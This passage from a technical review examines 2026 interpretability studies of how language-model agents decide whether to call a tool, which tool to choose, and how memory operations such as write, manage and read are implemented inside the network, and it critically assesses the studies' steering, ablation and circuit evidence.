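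The researcher also needs an alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that transforms the network's activations $h$ so that some coordinates of $\phi(h)$ represent "service needed". To intervene, the researcher replaces those coordinates and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back to activations. DAS usually restricts $\phi$ to rotations.

Without a restriction on $\phi$, the claim is almost empty. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a map exists between any algorithm and any network that performs the task. The most important assumption is that each prompt produces different activations. A flexible enough map can then identify the prompt from its activations and replace them with whatever activations give the required answer, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network only has to produce the output.

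In the experiments, complex maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a task like the Mary and John example, even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a trained model. The proof establishes only that a map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new prompts, so testing on held-out prompts is still worthwhile. But the results from random models show that high accuracy alone isn't enough to conclude that a model contains the proposed process.

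Researchers can restrict the map to linear functions, but this assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is evidence that some information isn't stored that way. Linear maps can also mislead, as the nonsense rule about gender and verbs shows. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests three further safeguards. Each variable in the algorithm should have a separate part of the system, tests should penalise a map that ignores real causal influences, and researchers should change several variables at once to expose interactions. According to the paper, these measures "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

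A researcher who claims to have found the tool router can add two controls. The same search, with an equally flexible map, should fail both in a copy of the model with random weights and for an invented rule that the model doesn't follow.

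## Testing the tool router

The label "tool router" covers two decisions. If the traveller asks "Can I still change my hotel?", the agent must decide whether to call a tool or answer directly. If it calls a tool, it must also choose among hotel search, flight search and payment. Research teams studied the two decisions separately in 2026, and their results don't show whether one internal process makes both.

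### Whether to call a tool

Many models begin every tool call with a special marker, so the first token of the output shows whether the model is calling a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Gong, Han and colleagues (a different team from the Gong and colleagues who studied backup heads) used this to study Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. They switched off the model's written reasoning so that it had to start with either the marker or ordinary text.

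An agent's prompt contains role instructions, tool descriptions, formatting rules and the user's request, so it is hard to isolate what makes the model call a tool. Gong and colleagues found that changing a single verb could change whether it did. When the model had a tool for writing files, "Save the function body in solve.py" produced a tool call, while "Explore the function body in solve.py" produced text. They built 500 such pairs from programming tasks, matching execution verbs such as "write" and "build" with analysis verbs such as "discuss" and "study", and kept only pairs in which the verb changed the outcome. They used 300 pairs to find the process and held back 200 to test it.

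They then used activation patching to copy the residual stream from the execution prompt into the run on the analysis prompt, one layer and position at a time. The verb's position mattered most in early layers, and the prompt's final position mattered most in later layers. At layer 24, copying the stream at the final position produced a tool call on all 200 test prompts.

To find what these states had in common, they averaged the difference between the two streams at that point:

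$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{execution}} - h_i^{\text{analysis}}\right)$$

Adding the tool-call vector, $\mu_\Delta$, on the analysis prompts raised the share of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it on the execution prompts lowered the share from 100% to 0%. The marker's average logit was 32.28 on execution prompts and 25.11 on analysis prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector raised the logit by 7.39, or 1.03 times the gap, and subtracting it lowered the logit by 7.48, or 1.04 times the gap. In a separate control, adding a random vector of the same length at layer 24 caused tool calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts. The vector's direction therefore matters, but vectors of this length can also cause some tool calls in other directions.

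The vector also worked on prompts about web search, databases and email, once the researchers had adjusted its length for each. It changed the decision in all 300 test pairs, whether they added or subtracted it. These prompts still had the same one-verb structure, so they are a fairly easy test of whether the vector generalises.

### Long conversations and other models

τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, provides a harder test. In its telecom conversations, Qwen3-8B had between 16 and 43 tools and had already read thousands of tokens of dialogue and earlier calls. Gong and colleagues applied the vector from the coding prompts at unit gain, meaning at its original length, without changing the conversation.

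They repeated the procedure in six other models, finding a new vector for each. The table shows how often, as a percentage, subtracting the vector suppressed a tool call and adding it turned a text reply into a call. The figures in brackets are for a random vector of the same length. For the Mistral and Granite models, they used retail conversations instead of telecom ones.

| Model | Layer altered, counting from 0 | Number of layers | Calls suppressed | Text replies turned into calls |
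|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 | 36 | 61.3 (0.5) | 83.0 (0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 36 | 36.7 (1.5) | 70.0 (0) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 | 40 | 97.0 (8.0) | 73.0 (0) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31 | 32 | 88.4 (0) | 7.5 (0) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31 | 32 | 91.3 (17.3) | 69.0 (0) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 25 | 40 | 75.0 (0.5) | 92.0 (0) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 35 | 40 | 95.5 (2.0) | 45.0 (0) |

The vector beats the random control in every model and in both directions, and this is good evidence for the causal grade. But Gong and colleagues describe the vector as both necessary and sufficient for the decision, and for Qwen3-8B that is true only on prompts like the original ones. In the telecom conversations, Qwen3-8B still made 63% of its calls after the vector was subtracted, so something else must have supported those calls. The result for Qwen3.5-4B also doesn't show that the vector transfers to new material, because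 its training pairs already came from telecom conversations.

The depth of the intervention also matters. In both Qwen3.5 models, the researchers altered the stream just before the last layer, where a vector may do little more than raise the marker's score. Qwen3-8B provides better evidence for an earlier decision. When the researchers converted its stream directly into word scores, a clear difference in preference for the marker appeared only at layer 27, after the point where the vector takes effect. The order was the same in Qwen3-4B, but the gap was only one layer. In the other five models, the difference appeared before the layer the researchers altered.

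At higher strengths, subtracting a random vector as a control can also suppress tool calls. Gong and colleagues tested requests that imply a need for a tool without naming an action, such as "I haven't gotten to ... yet". Subtracting the tool-call vector at unit gain suppressed 93.1% of Qwen3-8B's calls. At 1.5 times that length, it suppressed all of them, but a random vector of the same length suppressed 16.2% of calls in Qwen3-8B and 73.8% in Qwen3.5-9B. Much of the effect in Qwen3.5-9B at that strength could therefore be general disruption.

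### The prompt's share of the router

The text the scaffold puts in the prompt strongly affects whether the model calls a tool. Gong and colleagues removed parts of this text and measured the probability that Qwen3-8B would start with the marker. The table compares neutral requests, with verbs such as "handle" and "process", with requests to analyse.

| Scaffold text in the prompt | Neutral request | Analysis request |
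|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool descriptions and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| The same, with filler as long as the tool descriptions | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions and tool descriptions | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |

The format template specifies how to write a tool call. With the template alone, the model called a tool almost regardless of the request. The tool descriptions made its calls depend more on what the user wanted, and comparison with the filler indicates that only part of this effect came from the longer prompt. Without the template, calls almost disappeared. However, the template is also the part of the prompt that contains the marker, and the researchers counted only calls that began with that marker. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the missing format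 instructions rather than a weaker tendency to use tools.

Gong and colleagues conclude that the template creates a tendency to call tools, which analysis verbs suppress inside the network. Using transcoders on layers 20 to 23, they found that features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two kinds of prompt as features more active on execution prompts. One of them responded to "discuss" and "explore" and pushed the output towards words such as "none" and "nothing". Ablating the five strongest suppressing features raised the tool-call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while ablating random features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. These features therefore suppress tool calls, but ablating them closed only 9% of the difference along the tool-call vector.

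How much analysis verbs suppress tool calls depends on the baseline. In a related test, the model called a tool 32% of the time when the task had no verb and 87% of the time when it had a neutral one. The neutral verbs "handle" and "process" are mild instructions to act, so they may already have pushed the model towards a call. Compared with the task with no verb, execution verbs raise the call rate and analysis verbs lower it.

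The tool router isn't located entirely in the network. An engineer could reduce unnecessary tool calls by editing the format template, without changing the weights. The template has its effect through the network's computation, but the same weights behave very differently without it.

The available tools also affect whether the model makes a call. With a file-writing tool, "Write" produced calls 100% of the time and "Review" 4%. When the researchers replaced it with a tool for submitting reviews, "Review" produced calls 100% of the time and "Write" 34%. The model must therefore compare the request with the available tools before it decides whether to call one, and that comparison is already part of choosing a tool.

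### One direction, many components

A single direction can control a decision even if much of the network helps to compute that decision. Gong and colleagues searched for a small circuit behind the tool-call vector and found 18 components in Qwen3-8B. Copying the activations of those components from the execution prompt into the analysis run recovered the full preference for a call, but copying the activations of 18 random components recovered 98% of it. Replacing the 18 components' activations on the execution prompts reduced the preference by 60%. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the activations of a similar set of 20 components reduced the preference by 41%.

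A stricter test kept only selected connections between components active. The strongest 2,000 connections included all 18 components but recovered none of the preference. A circuit with 10,000 connections recovered 28% of it, and one with 100,000 recovered 81%. The larger circuit contained 1,075 components, nine tenths of the about 1,190 in Qwen3-8B if each attention head and each MLP layer counts as one.

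Researchers can use the vector to read and change the decision. But it doesn't identify a small group of components that could be called the router, separated from the rest of the network like a thick-walled room in Simon's building.

### Reading which tool the model will choose

For the second decision, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, started the tool call for the model and stopped just before the tool's name, so the model had to call a tool and could choose only which one. For each tool, they averaged the residual stream at the end of the prompt over two or three example requests, and called the result a tool vector. To predict the tool for a new request, they picked the one whose vector was closest in direction to that request's residual stream.

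On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use, this method identified the right tool for 74% of requests in Gemma 3 4B, 66% in Gemma 3 12B and 53% in Llama 3.1 8B. But a small text encoder given only the request, without the list of tools or the model's activations, identified the right tool for 81%. The method's result therefore doesn't meet even the readable grade.

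Two other experiments give better evidence. The first used conversations from an airline benchmark in which all the tools concern the same topic. Across five models, a probe correctly predicted which tool the model would call next in 61% to 89% of cases, at least 32 percentage points more than always guessing the most common tool. In the second, Wu and colleagues kept each request the same but deleted the tool it needed from the list. Final-layer activations from after the deletion predicted the tool the model chose instead better than those from before it. In 18 of the 21 cases where only one of the two predictions was right, it was the one based on activations from after the deletion. The activations therefore reflect the available tools as well as the topic of the request.

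The tool vectors can also be used to predict errors, because the model is more likely to choose the wrong tool when a request is about equally close to two of them. In four models, risk scores based on this had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78, with only 13 to 61 errors per model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. According to a study of attention described below, *Beyond the Black Box* by Tatsat and Shater (2026) presents a similar monitor that reads sparse features before a tool runs.

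### Steering the choice

To move the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, Wu and colleagues added a scaled difference between the two tool vectors to the stream $h$ at the end of the prompt:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\bar h_b - \bar h_a)$$

Most of the experiments used $\alpha = 0.7$. The table shows how often the model then wrote the full name of the target tool. Unless the table gives a different number of models, the results cover eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

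| Tools | Successful switches |
|---|---|
| 15 invented tools | 56–78% |
| 150 tools (three models) | 20–25% |
| Real airline tools | 47–77% |
| Real retail tools | 10–77% |
| ToolBench, 15 real tools in five domains | 23–37% |
| 15 tools with anonymous names such as "tool_07" (seven models) | At most 1% |

Without steering, the models chose the target in at most 1% of pairs of the 15 invented tools. Random vectors switched the choice in at most three of 210 pairs in the three models tested. So the steering works, and the failures help explain how it works.

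These experiments altered the last layer, which affects only the first token of the tool's name. Four of the invented tools, including get_weather and get_news, started with "get". Steering a weather request towards get_news raises the score of "get", which the model would have written anyway. The model then uses the unaltered prompt to finish the name as get_weather. Because of these shared first tokens, at most 165 of the 210 switches (79%) were possible, and the best models came close to that limit. Steering fails for the same reason when the tools have anonymous names, which all start with "tool".

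The failure on ToolBench is more serious because the steering vector carried the tool's topic rather than its identity. Tool names in ToolBench also share beginnings, such as "finance", and steering usually reached the right domain. But a vector averaged over each domain's tools succeeded and failed in the same cases as the vector for the exact tool, and steering never worked between two tools from the same domain. Steering from send_email to send_message, which do nearly the same thing, also failed in every trial on three models.

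These results could mean that the steering vector only makes a word more likely. To test this, Wu and colleagues built an output direction from the weights that turn the final stream into word scores. It raises the score of the target tool's name and lowers that of the original tool's name. In Qwen3-4B, the output direction switched 78% of sampled pairs at the last layer, compared with 67% for the steering vector. At layer 23 of 36, the steering vector switched 46%, while the output direction switched none.

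They then removed the steering vector's components along the output directions of the 15 tools. In the middle layers of three models, 92% to 100% of the successful switches remained, but at the last layer almost none did. This is the best evidence that part of the choice happens before the model prepares the output word. Gong and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the tool-call marker, so the results of their last-layer interventions are harder to interpret.

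Patching individual components suggests that the choice of tool is more concentrated in some models than in others. The five most important attention heads accounted for 22% of the summed effect of all heads in Gemma 3 4B and 6% in Qwen3-4B.

Steering the tool's name doesn't control the rest of the call. When the tool stayed the same, steering did not change "Tokyo" to "Paris" in any of 30 trials. In multi-turn airline tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the model's chosen tool with the one that the tool vectors predicted. The success rate changed by −30 to +5 percentage points across five models, but with only 20 tasks, none of the differences was statistically significant.

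### Attention to the right tool

*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models choose the wrong tool because they overlook the right one in a long list. Chen used 900 BFCL tasks, 300 for each of three models, and counted the available tool name with the highest probability as the model's choice. The models made 198 errors. In 80% of these, the model's attention at the end of the prompt went mostly to the correct tool's definition, compared with 21% expected by chance.

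Chen then tried to repair the errors. The table shows how many each method corrected, and how many previously correct choices it broke.

| Intervention | Errors corrected | Correct choices broken |
|---|---|---|
| Put the right tool first in the prompt | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| List the right tool twice | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Increase attention to the right tool's definition | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| The same, but only to its description, without its name | 43.9% | 38.7% |
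| Steer the residual stream towards the right tool | 90.9% | 1.9% |
| Raise the output score of the right tool's name | 59.1% | 0% |

Chen concludes that the model finds the right tool but fails to choose it. The attention results make it unlikely that most of the errors come from the model simply overlooking the right tool. The repairs are weaker evidence, because every method used the correct answer, and pushing the model hard enough towards a known answer will correct most mistakes, whatever their cause. The worse result for the description alone also suggests that increasing attention makes it easier for the model to copy the tool's name.

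Chen also takes it as evidence of a single bottleneck that the attention and residual-stream interventions corrected mostly the same errors, with a Jaccard index of 0.87. But two unrelated methods that each correct 90.9% of the errors would have an index of about 0.83 by chance, so the overlap adds little evidence for a bottleneck.

Chen's scoring method also produced many of the errors. When the models wrote their calls freely, as they do in ordinary use, they named the right tool in 92.9% of the matched tasks, which leaves about 64 errors instead of 198. The attention boost that worked best under Chen's scoring reduced the share of correct tool names to 20% in free writing, while a milder boost corrected 67% of errors and made 4% of the correct choices wrong.

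A more practical version doesn't require the correct answer in advance. When the model's prediction is uncertain, this version selects whichever of the three most likely tools receives the most attention. It raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9% under the same artificial scoring, but lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points in conversations with several steps.

### Damage to other abilities

None of these studies tested unrelated abilities, so none qualifies for the selective grade. The choices that broke in Chen's study were also choices of tools. The table shows what each team measured after altering the network.

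| Alteration | Whether to call a tool | Which tool to call | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract the tool-call vector (Gong and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Add the difference between two tool vectors (Wu and colleagues) | No, the prompt forced a call | Yes | No |
| Increase attention to a tool's definition (Chen) | No | Yes | No |

The gap matters most for the tool-call vector because that vector comes from contrasts such as "write" and "discuss". It may represent the difference between doing something and talking about it, with tool calls as one example. A researcher could check this by adding the vector when no tools are available and the user asks the model to discuss a poem. If the model starts writing a poem instead, the vector isn't specific to tools. The test should also include arithmetic and recall questions, with a random vector of equal length as a control.

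Filling the empty cells in the first two columns would show whether the tool router is one process or two. In Qwen3-4B, Gong and colleagues changed whether the model called a tool by intervening at layer 26, and Wu and colleagues' steering vector outperformed the output direction by the most at layer 25. Layers this close together could hold two processes or one that does both jobs. Distinguishing these would require a double dissociation, in which the tool-call vector changes how often the model calls a tool but not which one it picks, and the difference between two tool vectors changes which tool it picks but not how often it calls one. In agents that treat memory as a tool, the test should include decisions to add, update or delete a memory.

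## Testing memory

When the travel agent books a flight, it may use a seat preference from a database of past trips, the 900-euro limit from earlier in the conversation, and the fact that Lisbon is in Portugal, which the model learned in training. Designers call all three memory. In *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call these kinds external, contextual and parametric memory, and add a fourth for records of events and procedures across sessions. They note that researchers disagree about whether a document fetched by the scaffold is external or contextual memory. Tests inside the network can only examine how the model uses the document once it is in the prompt.

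| Kind of memory | Example | What could correspond to it inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| External store | Past trips in a database | Nothing for the store itself, but perhaps processes that decide what to save and that use what comes back |
| Context window | The 900-euro limit | Attention heads that find the figure and copy it |
| Weights | Lisbon is in Portugal | Parts of the MLP layers that supply the fact |

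### Facts in the weights and text in the prompt

A well-known attempt to locate facts in the weights is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They used a form of activation patching to find middle MLP layers that affect a model's answers about a subject, then changed one weight matrix $W$ in such a layer:

$$W' = W + uv^\top$$

For an input $x$, this edit changes the matrix's output by $u(v \cdot x)$. The change is large only for inputs that resemble $v$, which represents the subject, and $u$ pushes the model towards the new answer. Zhang and colleagues report that such edits work for single facts, but that long series of them easily disturb other facts. A successful edit is weak evidence that the layer originally held the fact, because patching results hardly help researchers choose the best layer to edit.

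For the context window, the corresponding parts are retrieval heads, which Wenhao Wu and colleagues described in 2024. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) summarises them as a small set of attention heads that copy text from the prompt. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tested their causal role by masking them. This destroyed recall from the prompt in an OLMo model and lowered it from 1.00 to 0.58 in Qwen2.5, while masking the same number of random heads had no effect. The paper calls this a double dissociation, but that would also require an ablation that harms a different ability and spares recall, which the paper lacks.

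*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) adds a second ability, answering questions such as "Which country does Paris belong to?" from the weights alone. Its measure is the relative drop in retrieval from the prompt minus the relative drop in recall from the weights, after ablating $k$ heads:

$$DS(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}$$

Here $R$ and $P$ are the scores on the two kinds of question, and the subscript 0 marks the intact model. A value of 1 means ablation eliminated retrieval and left recall unchanged. Ablation severely harmed retrieval and left recall near its original level. This is better evidence that the heads are selective, although questions about famous cities may be so easy that the model could still answer them after most kinds of damage.

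The heads may still do more than retrieve. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a Qwen model's accuracy at counting the items of a category in a long prompt was 16.5% after ablating 128 selected heads, compared with 91.3% after ablating random heads. Counting requires finding the items first, so the loss could come entirely from failed retrieval. The set of heads may also vary. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identifies the active heads from the current context, question and partial answer instead of using one fixed list.

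*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compares the heads that matter most for using knowledge in the prompt with those that matter most for using knowledge in the weights. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top 2% for each shared no heads. The top 8% shared 27% of their heads, more than three times the overlap expected by chance, and the top 20% shared 22%, which is close to chance. The most important heads seem to differ, but how separate the two groups look depends on how many heads are counted.

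### The write, manage and read calls

An agent with an external store has to do more than find text. Mao and colleagues studied three operations in mem0, a widely used open-source memory framework:

1. **Write.** After each conversation, the model extracts facts about the user, such as a preference for aisle seats.
2. **Manage.** The scaffold finds up to five stored facts that resemble a new one. The model compares the new fact with each of them and chooses to add, update, delete or do nothing.
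3. **Read.** When the user asks a question, the scaffold fetches five facts and the model answers from them.

The search for similar facts doesn't use the language model, but each operation calls it with its own prompt, which may or may not engage a different process inside the network. An error in any of these calls can go unnoticed at first. In one example, a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while the 8-billion-parameter model left the fact unchanged.

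Mao and colleagues compared mem0 with A-MEM, which stores each memory as a linked note with keywords, tags and a one-sentence context. A-MEM's write call generates the note, and its manage call determines whether the note should affect neighbouring notes, which links to strengthen, and how to rewrite the neighbours' descriptions. A-MEM has no model call for retrieval, so they wrote a read prompt that presents its notes to the model.

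Every prompt ended partway through a structured answer, just before the word of interest. For mem0's write call, that was the word after "User", usually a verb. For the manage call, it was the chosen action, and for the read call, it was the start of the answer. The prompts came from LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long conversation histories.

The researchers traced 200 successful prompts per operation in each model with the transcoder method described earlier. Then, on the 60 prompts they had held back, they ablated the ten features that had recurred most often in the traces. For the manage call in the smallest Qwen-3 model, ablating these features lowered the probability of the chosen action by 0.209, while ablating random features raised it by 0.050, a causal gap of 0.259.

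The table shows the results for mem0. Overlap is the Jaccard index between the top 30 features of two operations, with the number of shared features in brackets.

| Model | Write gap | Manage gap | Read gap | Write–read overlap | Write–manage overlap | Layer of the shared hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | .004 | .259 | .012 | .132 (7) | .071 (4) | None |
| Qwen-3 4B | .697 | .417 | .374 | .154 (8) | .071 (4) | 35 |
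| Qwen-3 8B | .224 | .172 | .142 | .111 (6) | .053 (3) | 34 |
| Qwen-3 14B | .351 | .048 | .146 | .091 (5) | .000 (0) | 38–39 |
| Gemma-3 1B | .06 | .27 | .05 | .11 (6) | Not reported | None |
| Gemma-3 4B | .29 | .41 | .33 | .277 (13) | Not reported | 31 |

### Managing before writing and reading

In the smallest Qwen-3 model, the gaps for write and read are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only the manage operation has a detectable circuit. From 4 billion parameters upwards, all three operations have one. The circuits appear in the same order in Gemma-3. Mao and colleagues call this "control before content", meaning that the ability to select what to do with a memory appears in smaller models than the ability to reliably extract or use its contents.

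However, the smallest model still recorded 54% of the relevant facts and answered 34% of the questions correctly. The traces hold attention fixed, so they can't show whether the model relied mainly on attention heads, which would be a natural way to copy a fact from a conversation. The result is therefore evidence about when circuits appear in the MLP layers, but not about when the abilities appear.

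The format of the answer may also explain the order. For manage, the model chooses among four words, while for write and read it can begin with almost any word. A-MEM's write call, which must produce a list of keywords, already had a sizeable causal gap in the smallest model. Mao and colleagues therefore limit the claim to mem0 and suggest that a small model can learn a small set of possible outputs first. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the model give its manage decision in free text and choose among four possible facts for write.

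In the 8-billion-parameter model, the manage circuit has two parts. Features in layers 13 to 18 respond to what the user said, whichever action the model chooses, and features in layers 19 to 28 help select the action. For example, one feature in layer 28 was among the 50 most influential in 92% of the held-out prompts where the model chose "update". But in 27% of the prompts where it ranked in the top 50, the model chose a different action. The features for "update" and "delete" also overlap a good deal, with a Jaccard index of 0.558.

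The write circuit in the same model looks different. For the sentence "I'm planning a trip to Hawaii", features in layer 22 respond to the speaker, one in layer 28 responds to the planning, and a cluster in layer 34 combines many kinds of information. The read circuit also reaches this cluster, which Mao and colleagues call the hub. Ablating the hub lowered the probability of the correct answer about 47 times as much as ablating a random feature in that layer.

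The size of a gap also depends on the transcoders used to measure it. With a different set of transcoders for Gemma-3 4B, the write gap fell from .29 to .20 and the write–read overlap from .277 to .15, although the hub stayed in layer 31. The transcoders for the 0.6B and 14B Qwen-3 models differ in type from those for the 4B and 8B models, so differences between those pairs may not come from scale alone.

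### How separate the operations are

In the Qwen-3 models, write shares five to eight of its top 30 features with read and zero to four with manage. This fits a division between handling content and choosing an action, but the contrast is small. In the 8-billion-parameter model, read shares six features with write and five with manage. In the smallest model, write and read share seven features although ablation revealed no working circuit for either, so shared features don't always mean a shared process.

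The main ablations also tested each circuit only on its own operation. Showing a double dissociation would require removing the write features during a manage call and the manage features during a write call. Without that test, and without tests on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic, the circuits meet the causal grade but not the selective one.

Even the causal evidence is uneven across whole runs of the agent. Mao and colleagues switched off a larger set of write and read features while the agent worked through the questions:

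| Model | Facts recorded, intact | Facts recorded, features off | Answers correct, intact | Answers correct, features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 83.8% | 79.4% | 56.2% | 53.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 90.0% | 24.0% | 57.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 92.2% | 96.8% | 58.6% | 59.8% |

The 4-billion-parameter model had by far the largest gap for write, yet it lost little when the features were turned off, possibly because the causal gap concerns a single word. After "User", the model can pick a different verb and still record the trip to Hawaii. The 14-billion-parameter model performed slightly better with the features off. Mao and colleagues attribute this to larger models spreading the work over more features. That may be right, since its write gap rose from .351 to .426 when they ablated 50 features instead of ten. But only the 8-billion-parameter model provides good evidence that the agent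 depends on these features to store and use facts.

### A hub for text in the prompt

Mao and colleagues argue that the model already has the hub and uses it whenever it bases an answer on supplied text, with or without a memory prompt. They say the hub exists in the "base model", but they mean the same chat model without a memory prompt. They didn't test the model as it was before chat training, so the hub could have formed during that training.

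Part of the evidence comes from A-MEM, where one hub feature in the 8-billion-parameter model ranks among the top five in all three operations. The hub therefore isn't specific to mem0's prompts, though under mem0 it isn't among the top features for manage. Mao and colleagues attribute this difference to A-MEM's manage call, which also rewrites notes and so has to extract content. However, the word they traced in that call is only the decision on whether the new note should change anything. If the hub matters there, it may not be limited to extracting content.

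Another test gave the model the same facts as an ordinary block of text, without calling them memories. The researchers measured how the hub's activations changed when facts were present:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\text{support}} + z_{\text{conflict}}) - z_{\text{null}}$$

Here $z$ is the vector of hub activations when the supplied fact is correct (support), wrong (conflict) or absent (null). The cosine similarity between $d$ for memory prompts and $d$ for plain text was .736, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Directions calculated from two random halves of the memory prompts had a similarity of .942. The hub therefore responds to supplied facts in a partly similar way with and without the memory label. This supports the idea of a general process, though the hub is so close to the output that it might also help produce answers that use no supplied text.

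### Transplants and steering

Mao and colleagues copied the hub's activations from one prompt into an unrelated one to find out what the hub carries. The table shows how many of 200 predictions changed.

| Source and destination | Model | Predictions changed | Fall in probability of the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read to read | 4B | 0 | 1 point |
| Read to read | 8B | 110 | 47 points |
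| Read to read | 14B | 10 | 1 point |
| Write to read | 8B | 20 | 18 points |
| Read to write | 8B | 185 | 72 points |

No transplant changed the prediction to the source prompt's answer. Mao and colleagues conclude that the hub holds a state that ties the answer to its context, not the answer itself. The transplants rule out a simple store of answers, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed state, because activations from an unrelated prompt could disrupt the output simply by not fitting the rest of the network. The effect is also large in only one of the three models.

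The steering test asked whether the hub controls how far the model trusts its memory. The researchers took 200 questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and supplied a false memory. They added $\beta d$ to the hub and measured the change in

$$M = \log P(\text{memory answer}) - \log P(\text{answer from the weights}).$$

If $d$ represents reliance on memory, a positive $\beta$ should raise $M$ and a negative one should lower it.

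| Model | β = −2 | β = −1 | β = −0.5 | β = +0.5 | β = +1 | β = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | −1.53 | −0.41 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.42 | −1.39 |
| 8B | −0.85 | −0.53 | −0.28 | +0.13 | +0.10 | −0.09 |
| 14B | −0.84 | −0.43 | −0.20 | +0.16 | +0.30 | +0.40 |

The largest model behaves as predicted. At β = +1, the odds of the memory answer over the other answer rise by about 35%. In the smallest of the three models, steering in either direction lowers $M$, as expected from general damage.

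Mao and colleagues also claim that memory prompts use their own direction within the hub. Their evidence is that at β = +1, the direction from memory prompts changed $M$ by −2.30 on memory prompts, while the direction from plain text changed it by only +0.32 on plain text. But −2.30 has the wrong sign, because by their definition adding the memory direction should make the model rely more on memory. In the test above, the same setting raised $M$ by 0.10 in the same model. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the claim has little support.

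### Finding the stage that failed

You can't tell from a wrong answer whether the agent failed to record a fact, overwrote it or ignored it when answering. Mao and colleagues used the circuits to tell these failures apart. They collected 193 questions that the 8-billion-parameter model had got badly wrong and rebuilt the read prompt for each. They then ablated 30 features typical of write, manage or read, one set at a time. They attributed each failure to the operation whose features, when ablated, lowered the probability of the model's answer the most.

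| Method | Failures assigned to the right stage |
|---|---|
| Ablation of the three sets of features | 76.2% |
| A language model that reads the full log | 73.1% |
| Probe trained on labelled failures | 67.4% |
| Classifier trained on the agent's behaviour | 63.4% |

The lead over the language model is six of the 193 cases, too few to show that circuits work better than reading the log. The paper gives 51.0% as the score for always guessing the most common stage, but that stage (read) accounts for 79 of the 193 failures, or 41%. Accuracy was 57.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 70.4% for the 14-billion-parameter one. With the 8-billion-parameter model's features, the method reached 68.3% and 72.5% on two other sets of questions.

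A language model assigned some of the reference labels and agreed with human judges 84% of the time, so the labels contain errors too. It is also unclear why ablating write features during a read call should show that an earlier write call failed. The method can still be useful for monitoring, which only requires activations that predict which stage failed, but it doesn't confirm that the write process itself broke down.

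### Recalling a fact and reasoning about it

An agent's planner has to reason with what its memory supplies, so a separate memory should survive damage to reasoning, and reasoning should survive damage to memory. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report exactly this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
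|---|---|---|
| Supposed recall circuit | −15% | −2% |
| Supposed reasoning circuit | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

The figures pass the crossover test, but they rest on 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, so a 15% drop is four or five answers. Some of the reasoning prompts also contained their own answer. In one, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. It could answer by copying "Europe" from the prompt. The paper places recall in early layers and reasoning in late ones, but the layers it lists as consistently specialising in reasoning are 1, 2 and 18.

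Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing any of the first few layers lowered accuracy at finding the value paired with a given key by up to 80 percentage points, while removing later ones made almost no difference. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on school mathematics problems depended on middle and deep layers as well. Removing just one of certain attention heads in layer 35 lowered accuracy on these problems by about 60 points.

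The comparison is flawed because the two tasks were scored differently. For retrieval, Song and colleagues checked which of several answers the model assigned the highest probability. For mathematics, the model had to write out a solution. When they scored one set of general knowledge questions both ways, only early layers mattered for likelihood, but middle and deep layers also mattered when the model wrote its answer. The apparent difference between retrieval and reasoning could therefore be a difference between ranking answers and writing them.

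An attention head that a model needs for mathematics isn't necessarily specialized for reasoning, just as a transistor that a computer needs to run Donkey Kong isn't specific to that game. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) removed one layer at a time from models that reason at length about competition mathematics. Removing almost any layer hurt performance, which makes a compact reasoning module unlikely, at least for problems this hard.

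### Weights that few tasks share

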